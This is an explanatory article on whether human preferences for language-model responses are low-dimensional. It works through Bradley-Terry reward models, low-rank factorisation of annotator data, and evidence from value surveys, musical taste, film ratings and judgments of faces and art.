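# Are human preferences low-dimensional? The evidence from annotators, surveys and reward models

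## What it means for preferences to be low-dimensional

Developers train large language models partly on human preferences. They show people, called annotators, two or more responses to the same prompt, record which one each annotator picks, and adjust the model towards the kind of response that annotators tend to choose. Annotators often disagree. Their preferences are low-dimensional if they all judge responses on the same few scales, such as how detailed or how friendly a response is, and differ only in how much weight they put on each scale.

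Papers now cite the low dimensionality of human preferences as an established observation. *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (2026), a proposal for aligning models with many people at once, cites earlier work for the claim that the diversity of annotators' preferences "can be captured in a low-dimensional subspace". Several different claims fit that wording, and evidence for one may not settle the others. Distinguishing them takes a little algebra.

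### Comparisons and the Bradley-Terry model

A comparison is one annotator's choice between responses to the same prompt. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey by Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), takes an example from PRISM, a dataset of feedback from about 1,500 people in 75 countries. The question was who the president of South Africa is. Flan-T5-XXL answered "Jacob Zuma". GPT-4 named Cyril Ramaphosa and suggested checking a current source, and the annotator preferred its answer. The comparison records only which response the annotator preferred, without a grade or a reason.

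The usual way to turn such choices into scores is a model that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Each response has a score r, and the probability that a person chooses response 1 over response 2 depends only on the score difference d = r₁ − r₂:

P(1 over 2) = 1 / (1 + e^(−d))

This is the logistic function. A difference of 0 gives a probability of 50 percent, a difference of 1 gives 73 percent, 2 gives 88 percent and −2 gives 12 percent. Solving for d gives d = ln(P / (1 − P)), so the score difference equals the logarithm of the odds, or log-odds, of the choice. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) derives the same formula by assigning each response a hidden positive strength. A response's chance of winning is its strength divided by the sum of the two strengths, and its score is the logarithm of its strength. A reward model is a language model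 that developers have altered to output such a score. They train it to make the choices in the data as probable as possible.

Only differences in score matter in the Bradley-Terry model. As Liu and colleagues point out, adding the same amount to every response's score leaves all the choice probabilities unchanged. The model also can't represent circular preferences. If the log-odds of A over B are 1 and those of B over C are 1, the log-odds of A over C must be 2, but real choices need not add up this way. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (2026) shows that when choices are close to coin flips, fitting a Bradley-Terry model amounts to discarding the circular part. In one of its examples, A is the best of three responses, but annotators attend far more closely when they compare B with C, and the fitted scores rank B first. Any low-dimensional structure that researchers find through Bradley-Terry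 is therefore structure in what remains after the circular part is discarded.

### Weights and components

An ordinary reward model gives each response a single score that applies to everybody. Describing disagreement requires separate scores for each annotator. A table of annotators' preferences has a row for each annotator and a column for each pair of responses, and each entry is the log-odds that the annotator prefers the first response in the pair. If annotators had nothing in common, a table for 1,000 annotators and 1,000 pairs would contain a million unrelated numbers.

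Under the low-dimensional hypothesis, each entry is a short sum:

log-odds = w₁φ₁ + w₂φ₂ + … + w_Kφ_K

A component is a scoring function that is the same for all annotators. Each φ is the difference between the two responses' scores on one component, and each w is the weight the annotator puts on that component. In matrix form, the table L equals WΦ, where W has one row of K weights per annotator and Φ has one column of K component differences per pair. The rank of L is the smallest K that reproduces the whole table. With K = 5, the million entries can be computed from 10,000 numbers.

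*LoRe* (Bose, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) borrows this factorisation from collaborative ranking, a technique for inferring a user's tastes from other users' choices. *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* (Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues, 2025) uses nearly the same one. Nobody can list every possible prompt and response as a column, so both methods compute the components from the text itself, which gives the components values even for responses no annotator has seen. *LoRe* starts from the text's embedding, the list of numbers a language model uses to represent a prompt and response.

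### A worked example

In a hypothetical example, four annotators each judge three pairs of responses that differ in two components, detail and warmth. In the detail pair, the first response is one unit more detailed and equally warm, a difference of (1, 0). In the warmth pair, it is one unit warmer and equally detailed, (0, 1). In the trade-off pair, it is one unit more detailed but one unit colder, (1, −1). The table gives the log-odds that each annotator prefers the first response, with the probability in brackets.

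| Annotator | Weights (detail, warmth) | Detail pair (1, 0) | Warmth pair (0, 1) | Trade-off pair (1, −1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ada | (2, 0) | 2 (88%) | 0 (50%) | 2 (88%) |
| Ben | (0, 2) | 0 (50%) | 2 (88%) | −2 (12%) |
| Cleo | (1, 1) | 1 (73%) | 1 (73%) | 0 (50%) |
| Dan | (−1, 1) | −1 (27%) | 1 (73%) | −2 (12%) |
| Mean weights | (0.5, 1) | 0.5 (62%) | 1 (73%) | −0.5 (38%) |

Dan's entry for the trade-off pair, for instance, is (−1 × 1) + (1 × −1) = −2. In every row the trade-off entry equals the detail entry minus the warmth entry, so the table has three columns but only rank 2. Low rank is useful because if you know how an annotator feels about the detail pair and the warmth pair, you can work out how they feel about the trade-off pair without asking.

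The subtraction works for the log-odds but not for the probabilities. Subtracting Ada's 50 percent from her 88 percent gives 38 percent, but she picks the first response of the trade-off pair 88 percent of the time. The table of probabilities has rank 3. Some methods look for low rank in the probabilities themselves, and *A Majorization-Minimization Gauss-Newton Method for 1-Bit Matrix Completion* (2023) distinguishes them from methods that use a function such as the logistic to link the low-rank table to the data. The work on annotators belongs to the second group, as does multidimensional item response theory, the branch of psychometrics that explains right and wrong test answers by a few abilities. *Empirical Bayes 1-bit matrix completion* (2026) gives this theory as a natural source of such tables.

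Researchers observe only yes-or-no answers, not the underlying log-odds, and usually for only a small part of the table. Each answer is like one flip of a biased coin, and this randomness helps researchers recover the log-odds. If annotators always chose the response with the higher score, Ada's choices would be the same whether her weight on detail was 2 or 200. Davenport, Plan and colleagues (2012) show in *1-Bit Matrix Completion* that without noise, very different tables can produce identical answers, even when researchers observe every entry. With noise, a person who chooses the more detailed response 73 percent of the time can be distinguished from one who chooses it 88 percent of the time. Davenport and colleagues also prove that if the hidden scores are bounded, researchers can accurately recover a square table from a number of answers proportional to its rank times its side length.

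The weights can also be split into a part the annotators share and a part specific to each of them. Their mean is (0.5, 1), so the group on the whole likes warmth and, more mildly, detail. Subtracting the mean leaves personal deviations of (1.5, −1) for Ada, (−0.5, 1) for Ben, (0.5, 0) for Cleo and (−1.5, 0) for Dan. In *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity*, Eldagla, Rane and colleagues (2026) build this split into the fitted model, writing each annotator's weights as a population term, which defines the shared direction, plus a deviation. The split needs a rule, because moving a constant from the shared term into everyone's deviation changes no prediction. Taking the mean is one such rule, while Eldagla and colleagues penalise the size of both parts during fitting.

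Comparing predictions made with and without the deviations shows how much they matter. In the example, predictions from each annotator's own weights are right about 74 percent of the time on average, while predictions from the mean weights are right about 63 percent of the time. Personal weights therefore improve accuracy by about ten points in this group. Even with the exact weights, about a quarter of the predictions are wrong, because annotators are not fully consistent and Ada, Ben and Cleo are each indifferent on one pair. An accuracy well below 100 percent is therefore not evidence against the model.

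### Four claims with one wording

**People lie near a subspace.** This is the claim about rank. If we draw each annotator as a point whose coordinates are their weights, everybody lies on a plane, though they can be anywhere on it. "Near" is needed because real tables rarely have exactly low rank. If Ada also had a slight dislike of bullet points that nobody shared, the rank could rise by one while a plane still described the group almost perfectly. Davenport and colleagues note that in many applications the singular values, which measure how much of a table each successive dimension carries, shrink gradually towards zero instead of dropping to it abruptly.

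**People form clusters.** A thousand annotators could fall into four groups of 250, one with exactly Ada's weights, one with Ben's, and so on, or they could be scattered evenly over the same plane. The rank is 2 in both cases, but only the first population consists of types, and it has four types in two dimensions. *Linear Latent Structure Analysis* states that the dimension never exceeds the number of classes and may be much smaller. An analyst who fits only classes to people who vary smoothly can end up with too many classes, and one who fits only continuous scales to distinct types can end up with too many scales. Lubke and Neale (2008), in *Distinguishing between latent classes and continuous factors with categorical outcomes*, recount earlier simulations in which it was usually possible to choose the right kind of model, as long as the data met its assumptions.

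**People share one direction and barely deviate from it.** The squared log-odds in the example add up to 24 units, of which the shared direction accounts for 6 and the deviations for 18. If every deviation were a tenth of its size, the rank would still be 2 and the components would still be detail and warmth, but the shared direction would account for 97 percent of the total, and a single reward model would serve everybody nearly as well as four personal ones. Two components would fit this population well, but we could infer almost nothing from that about how much people disagree.

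**People give the same few reasons.** All four annotators might mention detail and warmth when asked to explain their choices, including Dan, who counts detail against a response. If all four instead had the weights (0.5, 1), they would still mention both, but the table would have four identical rows and rank 1. So people can give the same short list of reasons whether or not they agree completely. There can also be more reasons than dimensions, because reasons with different names overlap. Eldagla and colleagues had a language model write pairs of responses that differed in one of eleven named concepts, then computed a direction in the embedding for each concept. The effective rank of the eleven directions, which discounts dimensions carrying little of the variation, was about 3.5. Five concepts to do with quality had an effective rank of 1.5, and the directions for safety and for values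 were almost parallel.

### Signs, and why the components are not unique

Dan's weight on detail is negative, which some methods do not allow. If the weights on detail and warmth cannot be negative, neither can the log-odds on the detail pair, so the model predicts that every annotator will choose the more detailed response at least half the time. Dan chooses it 27 percent of the time. The closest such a model can get is a detail weight of zero, which would mean he is indifferent to detail when he dislikes it.

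A different choice of components removes Dan's negative weight. If we keep detail but replace warmth with "warmth minus detail", Ada's weights become (2, 0), Ben's (2, 2), Cleo's (2, 1) and Dan's (0, 1). None is negative, and every log-odds in the table stays the same. But the weights now describe the people differently. Cleo, who cared equally about detail and warmth, now puts twice as much weight on detail as on the other component, and Dan, who disliked detail, now puts no weight on it.

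We cannot tell which of the two descriptions is right, however many comparisons we collect. For any invertible K-by-K matrix R, WΦ equals (WR⁻¹)(RΦ), so each R gives another set of components and matching weights that make identical predictions. Factor analysis has long had the same problem. *Clustering and Classification via Cluster-Weighted Factor Analyzers* (2012) notes that with more than one factor, the loadings, which link factors to measurements, are unidentifiable because rotating the factors leaves the model unchanged. Shenfeld and colleagues ran into the problem during training, when either the weights or the components could grow very large, so they added a penalty on the size of the weights. Eldagla and colleagues go further and conclude that a statement about a single raw component, such as how closely it aligns with "helpfulness", is meaningless in their model, because a suitable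 R can produce any alignment. They report the shared direction and each annotator's whole direction, which stay the same whichever components are used. Where they need separate axes, they take the principal axes of the deviations and rotate them by a standard rule, which makes the axes reproducible but does not show that people actually judge on those scales.

Sign constraints rule out some descriptions but leave many, and they can also change the number of components needed. Bose and colleagues require the weights to be non-negative and to sum to one. With two components, this confines every annotator to the line segment between them. In the example, Ada, Ben and Cleo lie on one line but Dan does not, so the model would need three components even though the group's table has rank 2.

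Eldagla and colleagues observed the effect in a simulated population of 60 annotators, in which at least two annotators had opposite preferences on 37 percent of distinct response pairs. With a single component and non-negative weights, the method of Bose and colleagues predicted 51 percent of unseen choices, which is about chance. A single component with signed weights predicted 89 percent. The non-negative method needed two components to match that, as the algebra suggests, because adding a second component that is the reverse of the first is equivalent to allowing negative weights on the first. Two papers that both report five components may therefore be describing tables of different rank.

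### Choosing the number of dimensions

Real tables are noisy, so an analyst has to decide how many dimensions to keep. One way is to look at how much variance each dimension explains. For a table of continuous numbers, the best rank-K approximation keeps the K dimensions with the largest singular values (the Eckart-Young theorem). In the example, the first dimension accounts for 75 percent of the squared log-odds, the second for 25 percent and the third for none. The first dimension is "detail minus warmth" and the second is "detail plus warmth", so they differ from the two components the example started with.

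These percentages depend on choices that reports do not always state. Subtracting the mean annotator before the calculation, so that only disagreement remains, raises the first dimension's share from 75 to 94 percent. Dropping the trade-off pair and keeping the mean gives each of the two dimensions 50 percent. If no pair had differed in warmth, the rank would have been 1, whatever the annotators felt about warmth. Computing the shares from yes-or-no answers instead of log-odds lowers them sharply. With answers coded as +1 and −1, the true weights of Ada, Ben, Cleo and Dan would account for only about 31 percent of the variation in one round of answers, and chance would account for the rest.

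Analysts also plot the singular values in descending order and look for an elbow, the point after which the curve flattens. Alternatively, they fit the model with increasing numbers of components and measure held-out accuracy, the share of comparisons not used in fitting that the model predicts correctly. Shenfeld and colleagues used both methods. With 40 choices per user, components beyond the sixth added little to their held-out measure, which is related to accuracy, and the elbow was also at about six. But language models simulating PRISM's participants supplied the annotations, so the six dimensions describe the preferences of simulated annotators.

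Prediction on held-out data is the most demanding of these criteria, as it penalises components that only fit noise. It gives the number of dimensions that the data can support, which may be lower than the number that exist. Every extra component adds a weight to estimate for each annotator, and ten recorded choices per annotator are too few to estimate many weights. Similar components also merge. Eldagla and colleagues built their simulated annotators from ten concepts, and held-out accuracy stopped rising at four components. None of the criteria is decisive. *Latent Dirichlet Analysis of Categorical Survey Responses* (2019) finds shortcomings in each of the many proposed solutions to the related problem of choosing a number of latent classes.

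### Why several people must judge the same pairs

Suppose Ada had judged only the detail pair, Ben only the warmth pair and Dan only the trade-off pair. Each column of the table would then have a single entry, and one component with a weight of 1 for everybody would fit all the entries perfectly. The three would appear to agree completely, and we could not tell from the data that Dan would have chosen differently from Ada on the detail pair.

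Anonymous answers hide disagreement in a similar way. When the four annotators judge the detail pair many times, the more detailed response wins 60 percent of the time. Four identical annotators, each with log-odds of 0.39, would produce the same total, so a researcher who keeps only the totals cannot tell the two groups apart. Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, prove that this ambiguity is general. Anonymous two-way choices cannot show whether an even split comes from people who all waver, two camps that never waver, or people with no preference whom the form forced to choose. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) also proves that no estimator in a broad class can consistently estimate how much scores vary between people without information about who gave which answer.

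Asking the same person twice separates wavering from lasting disagreement between people. On the detail pair, two answers from annotators picked independently at random differ 48 percent of the time, while two answers from the same annotator differ 37 percent of the time. Saravanan and colleagues show that the gap, here 11 points, is exactly the part of the disagreement that persists. Their result assumes that a person's two answers are independent, which fails if people remember their first answer.

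Most preference datasets fall short of this design. PRISM's comparisons come from separate conversations, so its participants did not judge the same prompts. Shenfeld and colleagues call the learning problem ill-posed unless several users have judged the same pair of responses, so they filled in PRISM with simulated annotations. Bose and colleagues fit their model to PRISM's real comparisons without that step, using the embedding to make up for the missing overlap. If Ada and Dan judged different pairs, but the responses within each pair differ in similar ways, the model treats the two pairs as similar. The number of dimensions then depends partly on the assumption that responses close together in the embedding are also alike in the respects that people care about.

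## Earlier evidence from value surveys, musical taste and recommendation systems

Alignment researchers who describe annotators by a few components usually assume that this is possible and cite research from other fields in support. Shenfeld and colleagues assume that preferences "lie on a low-dimensional manifold" and cite Rentfrow, Goldberg and Levitin's 2011 model of musical taste. Bose and colleagues cite two 2015 papers on collaborative ranking, one by Lu and Negahban and one by Park and colleagues. In *Learning a Canonical Basis of Human Preferences from Binary Ratings*, Vodrahalli, Wei and Zou (2025) looked for the reasons behind annotators' choices and found it unsurprising that a small set of reasons covers much of the variation between people. They point to eigenfaces and personality tests such as the Big Five as precedents.

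None of this earlier work measured judgments of language model responses, and some of it did not measure preferences at all. Turk and Pentland's eigenfaces are a small set of images that a computer can combine to approximate photographs of many faces. They describe variation in faces rather than in people's preferences. The Big Five summarise personality in five traits, such as extraversion and agreeableness. Agreeableness may well affect which chatbot answers a person prefers, but that doesn't tell us how many dimensions those preferences have.

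The ranking papers have another limitation as evidence. According to Bose and colleagues, assuming low rank makes the problem solvable. Each user compares only a few items, so nobody can fill in the rest of the table without assuming that users resemble one another in some way. Success under that assumption counts in its favour, but the papers assume low rank rather than finding it in the data.

However, researchers have measured human values and tastes directly, on a much larger scale than any study of annotators. The best-known result is a map of the world's values with only two axes.

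### Two axes for country averages

The World Values Survey asks people in many countries about religion, family, politics, work and sexual morality. The political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel condensed the answers into a map that gives each country a position on two axes.

Five items define the axis from traditional to secular-rational values: how important God is in the respondent's life, whether children should learn obedience and religious faith or independence and determination, whether abortion is ever justifiable, how proud the respondent is of their nationality, and whether more respect for authority would be good. Another five define the axis from survival to self-expression values: whether the respondent puts economic and physical security ahead of self-expression and quality of life, how happy they are, whether they have signed or would sign a petition, whether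 homosexuality is ever justifiable, and whether most people can be trusted.

The axes come from factor analysis. Researchers average each item within each country to get a table with a row per country and a column per item. They then look for a few hidden scores per country, called factors, that reproduce the correlations between the columns. An item's loading measures how strongly it is associated with a factor. The method is closely related to the factorisation of annotators' scores, with countries in place of annotators and factor scores in place of weights.

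Inglehart and Welzel report in *Exploring the Unknown* (2005) that two factors accounted for over half of the cross-national variance in more than twenty variables. For the ten items behind the map, the two factors account for more than 70 percent. The figure is higher for the smaller set partly because of how researchers choose items. The survey has several hundred variables, and *World Value Survey Data*, a guide to selecting some of them for a model, favours those that measure the two axes. Two factors will therefore explain a larger share of the variance in such items than in the whole questionnaire.

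The same two factors emerged when researchers repeated the analysis of the 1990–91 surveys on those of 1995–98, which included 23 additional countries. Inglehart and Oyserman (2004) also argue that the contrast between individualism and collectivism, which cross-cultural psychologists had studied separately, lies on the same axis as the contrast between survival and self-expression.

Country averages may fit the map's two axes so well because a few large forces act on whole societies. Inglehart and Welzel tried to predict countries' positions on the map from wealth, the industrial or service share of the workforce, years of communist rule and a constant for each cultural zone, such as Protestant Europe. Their model explained 82 percent of the variance in position in the first three waves of surveys. On the survival axis, economic factors alone explained 76 percent of the variance and cultural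 zones alone explained 53 percent. On the traditional axis, economic factors alone explained 33 percent and cultural zones alone explained 56 percent. The shares don't add up because the two sets of factors overlap. If growing richer shifts a society's average answers on happiness, trust and homosexuality together, those averages will fall on one axis, even if the three attitudes are barely connected in any one person's mind.

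The names of the axes also depend on how the analyst chooses to rotate the factors, and as in any factor analysis, rotation doesn't change the fit. Rich societies tend to score high on both axes, so rotating them by 45 degrees would give one axis that roughly follows wealth and another for the variation that wealth doesn't explain.

### Why averages can share an axis that people do not

According to the World Values Survey's *WVS Cultural Map* (2023), human belief systems "boil down to" the two dimensions. But the points on the map are societies, and a claim about human belief systems needs evidence about individuals. The difference matters for alignment because researchers have used the axes to test how much choice a set of model responses gives annotators.

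In a hypothetical survey that shows what can go wrong, four people in each of three countries rate their national pride and the importance of religion from 0 to 10.

| Country | Answers (religion, pride) | Country average |
|---|---|---|
| A | (2, 2), (2, 6), (6, 2), (6, 6) | (4, 4) |
| B | (3, 3), (3, 7), (7, 3), (7, 7) | (5, 5) |
| C | (4, 4), (4, 8), (8, 4), (8, 8) | (6, 6) |

The country averages lie exactly on a line, so one axis accounts for 100 percent of the variance between countries. Within each country the two answers are unrelated, so a resident of country A who rates religion 6 is as likely to rate pride 2 as 6. If we pool all twelve people, the best single axis accounts for 57 percent of the variance, compared with the 50 percent it would account for if the two items were unrelated. People's answers on religion explain only 2 percent of the variance in their answers on pride.

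Drawing conclusions about individuals from averages in this way is called the ecological fallacy. The mistake is tempting because averaging removes nearly all individual variation. In a sample of 1,000 people who vary as much as these do, individual variation would move a country's average by only about 0.06 points, so even small differences between countries would stand out.

In the real survey data, the items also correlate more weakly among individuals than among country averages, though the difference is less extreme. Inglehart and Baker (2000), in *Modernization, Cultural Change, and the Persistence of Traditional Values*, used data from 65 societies and found that members of different religions within a society differed much less than societies did from each other. But this again compares groups rather than individuals. Two religious communities in Country A could have the same average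 even if the members of each ranged from 2 to 6 on both questions.

### Whether the axes mean the same everywhere

Even among individuals, the items might measure different things in different places. Refusing to sign petitions counts towards survival values on the map. A refusal may well reflect a lack of interest in self-expression where signing is safe, but people who could lose their jobs for signing may refuse out of fear even if they value self-expression highly.

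Researchers can test for this problem with multigroup confirmatory factor analysis. They fit the same factor model to the individuals in each country and check whether each item has the same loading everywhere. A stricter test also checks whether people with equal factor scores give the same average answer to each item, regardless of country. If the loadings differ, a one-point difference on the axis doesn't mean the same thing in both countries. If only the stricter test fails, researchers can still study how the items relate within each country, but they can't safely compare the countries' averages.

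In 2016 Alemán and Woods applied tests of this kind to the survey's value axes and concluded that the scores are not generally comparable across countries. Welzel and Inglehart replied that their theory concerns societies, not individuals. They argued that an index whose items correlate only weakly among individuals can still have strong links to development and democracy at the country level. The close relation between wealth and the survival axis is one such link.

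The reply is a reasonable defence of the map as a description of countries, but it gives little support for using the map as evidence about individual preferences. To predict what an annotator will choose, a researcher needs individuals' answers to different questions to correlate, and Welzel and Inglehart argue that the map does not require this.

### Five factors of musical taste

The music study that Shenfeld and colleagues cite is closer to the annotator problem, because it concerns what individuals like. Earlier researchers had mostly asked people to rate genre names. *Musical Preferences are Linked to Cognitive Styles* explains why this is unreliable. Two people who give a genre the same rating may have different music in mind, since "jazz" covers both Louis Armstrong and John Coltrane, and "rock" covers Billy Joel as well as much harder music. Rentfrow, Goldberg and Levitin instead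 played excerpts from a wide range of genres to four independent samples of listeners and asked how much they liked each excerpt.

Researchers concluded that five factors underlie musical preferences. *Perceptual (but not acoustic) features predict singing voice preferences* lists them as Mellow, Unpretentious, Sophisticated, Intense and Contemporary, whose initials spell MUSIC. Mellow music is smooth and relaxing. Unpretentious music includes country and singer-songwriters, and Sophisticated music includes classical, opera and jazz. Intense music is loud and forceful, and Contemporary music is rhythmic, such as rap and funk. Each listener has a score on all five factors, so they are dimensions rather than types of listener.

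This evidence is better in one respect than most preference data for language models. The listeners rated the same set of excerpts, so the researchers could see directly whether people who liked one excerpt also liked another. With PRISM, researchers have to infer this from how similar the texts are.

The five-factor result still depends on what people rated. An earlier model by Rentfrow and Gosling used 14 broad styles and had four factors. *Musical preferences of Brazilian high school students* lists them as follows: blues, jazz, classical and folk; alternative rock and heavy metal; country, soundtracks, religious music and pop; and rap, soul, funk and electronic music. The later model also groups styles differently, separating country from mainstream pop and rap from many other styles.

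A survey that asks only about broad genres can't detect differences in taste among fans of the same genre. *You don't know a person('s taste)* (Siebrasse and Wald-Fuhrmann, 2023) surveyed a representative sample of 2,086 people in Germany about genres and their sub-genres. Of these, 1,749 liked at least one of European classical music, electronic dance music, metal, pop and rock. The fans of each genre fell into four to six classes of taste.

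Those classes may, however, be ranges on continuous scales rather than separate types of listener. In each genre, three of the classes differed only in how much their members liked all the sub-genres, and the remaining one to three leaned towards or away from the easier, more mainstream variants. Siebrasse and Wald-Fuhrmann used latent profile analysis, which fits only classes. If enthusiasm were a single continuous scale, this method could be expected to divide it into low, medium and high classes. Two scales, one for enthusiasm and one for preferring mainstream over harder or more sophisticated music, might describe a genre's fans about as well as five classes.

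The music findings are also limited as evidence about annotators because factor analysis works on correlations, which leave out each excerpt's average rating. If everybody loved one excerpt and hated another, that agreement would not appear in any factor. Correlations also put all items on the same scale, so an excerpt that listeners barely disagree about can count as much as one that divides them sharply. The five factors therefore describe the pattern of people's deviations from the average listener but not the size of those deviations. Shenfeld and colleagues can reasonably take from the music study that personal tastes are correlated, but this doesn't mean that personal weights will improve predictions much.

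### Film ratings and ranks in the hundreds

Recommendation systems provide a different kind of test, because companies need good predictions and don't need to name the factors. A film service has a table of ratings with a row for each customer and a column for each film, and nearly all the cells are empty. Matrix factorisation fits K weights per customer and K scores per film to the known ratings, much as the annotator model does with comparisons, and then predicts the missing ones.

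Mathematicians call such a table low-rank if K is much smaller than both the number of customers and the number of films, so a large low-rank table can still have many components.

Koren, Bell and Volinsky (2009), in *Matrix Factorization Techniques for Recommender Systems*, reported results on data that Netflix released for a public prediction contest, with more than 100 million ratings by about 500,000 customers of more than 17,000 films. Prediction error kept falling as the number of factors rose from dozens into the hundreds. A model with 100 factors is low-rank in the technical sense. It replaces a table of 8.5 billion cells with about 52 million numbers, and its rank is less than 1 percent of the number of films. But 100 factors is far more than a phrase like "a few shared dimensions" suggests.

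This contrasts sharply with the five or six components in some studies of annotators. Judgments of chatbot answers may be simpler than judgments of films, but the difference could also come from the amount of data per person. The average Netflix customer in the data had rated about 200 films, and a rating on a five-star scale usually carries more information than a choice between two options. If annotators with a hundred separate tastes each supplied only ten comparisons, a model fitted to their choices would still do best with a handful of components. A fair comparison would require annotators who each make hundreds of choices.

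Each film in the Netflix contest data had nearly 6,000 ratings on average, so the method could learn a film's scores without knowing anything about its content. Alignment methods have to compute a response's scores from its text, because nearly every response is new, and the Netflix result gives no evidence that this works.

### Low rank without a few causes

Udell and Townsend (2017) argue in *Why are Big Data Matrices Approximately Low Rank?* that even if a few components fit a table well, it doesn't follow that people have only a few underlying reasons for their answers. They call their main result "bad news for those who attempt to find meaning in low rank structure".

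Udell and Townsend consider tables in which each row i has a hidden vector αᵢ, each column j has a hidden vector βⱼ, and the entry is f(αᵢ, βⱼ) for some function f. In a table of film ratings, αᵢ would describe a person and βⱼ a film. The vectors can have thousands of coordinates, but their magnitude must be bounded and f must be smooth, so small changes in the vectors cause only small changes in the entry. The ε-rank of a table is the smallest rank of any table that differs from it by at most ε in every cell. Udell and Townsend prove that, for a fixed f, the ε-rank grows no faster than the logarithm of the table's size.

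The proof has two steps. First, a Taylor expansion writes f as a sum of terms, each the product of a quantity that depends on the row and one that depends on the column. This makes the table a product of two sets of vectors, up to a small error, but the vectors may be very long. The second step shortens them using the Johnson-Lindenstrauss lemma, which states that any n points in a high-dimensional space can be mapped into a space whose dimension is proportional to log n while nearly preserving their distances. The mapping also nearly preserves the inner products between the vectors, which give the table's entries.

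Udell and Townsend conclude that the ε-rank of such a table grows slowly "no matter how many genres or topics generate the data". Budzinskiy (2024), in *When big data actually are low-rank*, shows that this is not literally true. If it were, low rank would be nearly worthless as evidence about psychology. The theorem is correct, but its bound contains constants that depend on the number of hidden dimensions, m. In the original proof these constants exceed m to the power m, which is ten billion for only ten hidden traits. Budzinskiy improves the dependence on m to an exponential one, but can remove it only for narrower classes of function.

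One of those classes consists of functions of the inner product of the two vectors, including the inner product itself, which is the form of the annotator model. So the theorem applies to annotators, with any number of components, but the question remains how large a table it needs.

Suppose, as an extreme case, that each of 100,000 annotators cares about a different one of 100,000 pairs, with log-odds of 1 on that pair and 0 on all others. Their table of log-odds has rank 100,000. By Budzinskiy's calculation, some table of rank 21,713 or less comes within 0.1 of every entry, which is an error of at most about 2.5 percentage points for probabilities near one half. So a table of much lower rank can closely match every cell even when the annotators share no tastes.

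But 21,713 is a large number of components. With this tolerance, the bound is smaller than the table's dimensions only when there are at least 18,964 rows and columns, and PRISM has about 1,500 participants. For a table of 1,000 annotators and 1,000 pairs, the bound is above 13,000, which is uninformative because the rank can't exceed 1,000. So if five components fit a table of that size well, the theorem doesn't explain why.

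The measure of error also matters. In the extreme case, no table of rank 21,713 can explain more than about 22 percent of the squared log-odds, because each of the 100,000 dimensions carries an equal share. Small errors across ten billion cells can add up to much more than the 100,000 real opinions. Udell and Townsend's objection therefore applies less to studies that report explained variance or held-out accuracy than to studies that report only a small typical error.

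Their own simulation shows how absolute error can mislead. They drew hidden vectors at random from a sphere in 1,000 dimensions, set each entry to exp(−‖α − β‖²), and built tables with 300 to 3,000 rows and columns. For the larger tables and looser tolerances, the rank they needed grew roughly logarithmically. But random vectors in 1,000 dimensions are almost perpendicular, so nearly all of these entries are close to exp(−2), or 0.135, and a typical entry differs from that value by only about 0.009. The loosest tolerance was 0.03, so a table with the same number in every cell would be within it in almost every cell. A low absolute error would also be easy to reach with annotators who agreed about nearly everything.

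Udell and Townsend's warning still holds in a weaker form, because the number of components can differ from the number of causes even in small tables. Suppose fifty unrelated tastes influence people's choices, and each accounts for half as much variance as the one before. The first three would account for 87.5 percent of the variance, and an analyst with noisy data would probably keep those three and miss the other 47.

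The count can also come out too high. Suppose people differ only in how long they like an answer to be. A person with preferred length a gives an answer of length b the score −(a − b)². When they compare answers of lengths b₁ and b₂, the log-odds are

2a(b₁ − b₂) − (b₁² − b₂²)

This is a sum of two components. The first has a weight, 2a, that varies from person to person, and the second has the same weight for everyone, so the table of log-odds has rank 2 although people differ in only one trait. Subtracting the average annotator's log-odds before counting dimensions would cancel the second component and leave one dimension.

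## Shared axes and personal weights in ratings of faces, art, photographs and jokes

The studies of music and film show that people's tastes correlate, but not whether people differ only in how much they care about each dimension or also in which end of it they like. In the worked example, Ada and Cleo put different positive weights on detail, while Dan's weight is negative. *The shape of individual differences in judgment* (Higashi, 2026), a single-author preprint, compares the two possibilities on judgments of faces, artworks, photographs and jokes. It reanalyses ten public datasets with about 20,000 raters, plus two smaller datasets.

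### Four nested models

The question goes back to research on similarity judgments. Researchers used to average such judgments over people and treat individual differences as random variation, as Willem Heiser recounts in a 2016 commentary for the Psychometric Society. Doug Carroll and Jih-Jie Chang instead gave each person their own weights on a set of shared dimensions, in *Analysis of Individual Differences in Multidimensional Scaling* (1970). Their model, INDSCAL, computes how far apart two stimuli seem to a person as

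d² = w₁(x₁ − y₁)² + w₂(x₂ − y₂)² + …

where x and y are the positions of the two stimuli on the shared dimensions and the w's are the person's weights. A large weight stretches a dimension and a weight of zero removes it. A more general model, IDIOSCAL, also lets each person rotate the dimensions before weighting them.

Lingoes and Borg (1978), in *A Direct Approach to Individual Differences Scaling Using Increasingly Complex Transformations*, objected that adding personal weights to a common map might barely improve the fit. They proposed fitting increasingly flexible models in sequence and interpreting the weights only if they improved the fit substantially.

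Higashi also fits a sequence of models, but judges them by how well they predict new people. Each stimulus has a position on eight shared dimensions. Each person has a latent representation, a set of four numbers that a neural network infers from a sample of their judgments. For ratings, a second network converts the four numbers into eight weights, and the predicted rating is the weighted sum of the stimulus's eight positions plus a constant. The four models differ in what the second network may do:

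- D0 has no individual differences. Everybody has the population weights.
- D1 multiplies each population weight by a positive number that varies from person to person, so people differ in emphasis but never in direction.
- D2 adds a personal amount to each population weight, which can turn a positive weight negative.
- D3 adds to D2 a personal offset for each individual stimulus.

The mean weights in the worked example were 0.5 for detail and 1 for warmth. From these, D1 can produce Cleo's weights of (1, 1) and get arbitrarily close to Ada's (2, 0) and Ben's (0, 2). D2 can produce all four people's weights, but D1 can't produce Dan's (−1, 1), because that would require multiplying the mean detail weight by −2.

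The offsets in D3 represent reactions that a stimulus's position on the shared dimensions doesn't explain. For example, someone might love a painting because it hung in their grandmother's kitchen. If most disagreement were of this kind, a person's weights would be little help in predicting their next judgment. No low-dimensional description would be adequate, because a table of everyone's judgments could need nearly as many components as there are stimuli.

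To compare the four models, Higashi divided the raters into ten groups and trained each model on nine of them. For each person in the tenth group, the model inferred the four numbers from some of their judgments and predicted the rest. Extra flexibility helps only if it captures a pattern that also appears in people the model wasn't trained on. For example, if D2 predicts new people's judgments no better than D1, reweighting appears to be enough.

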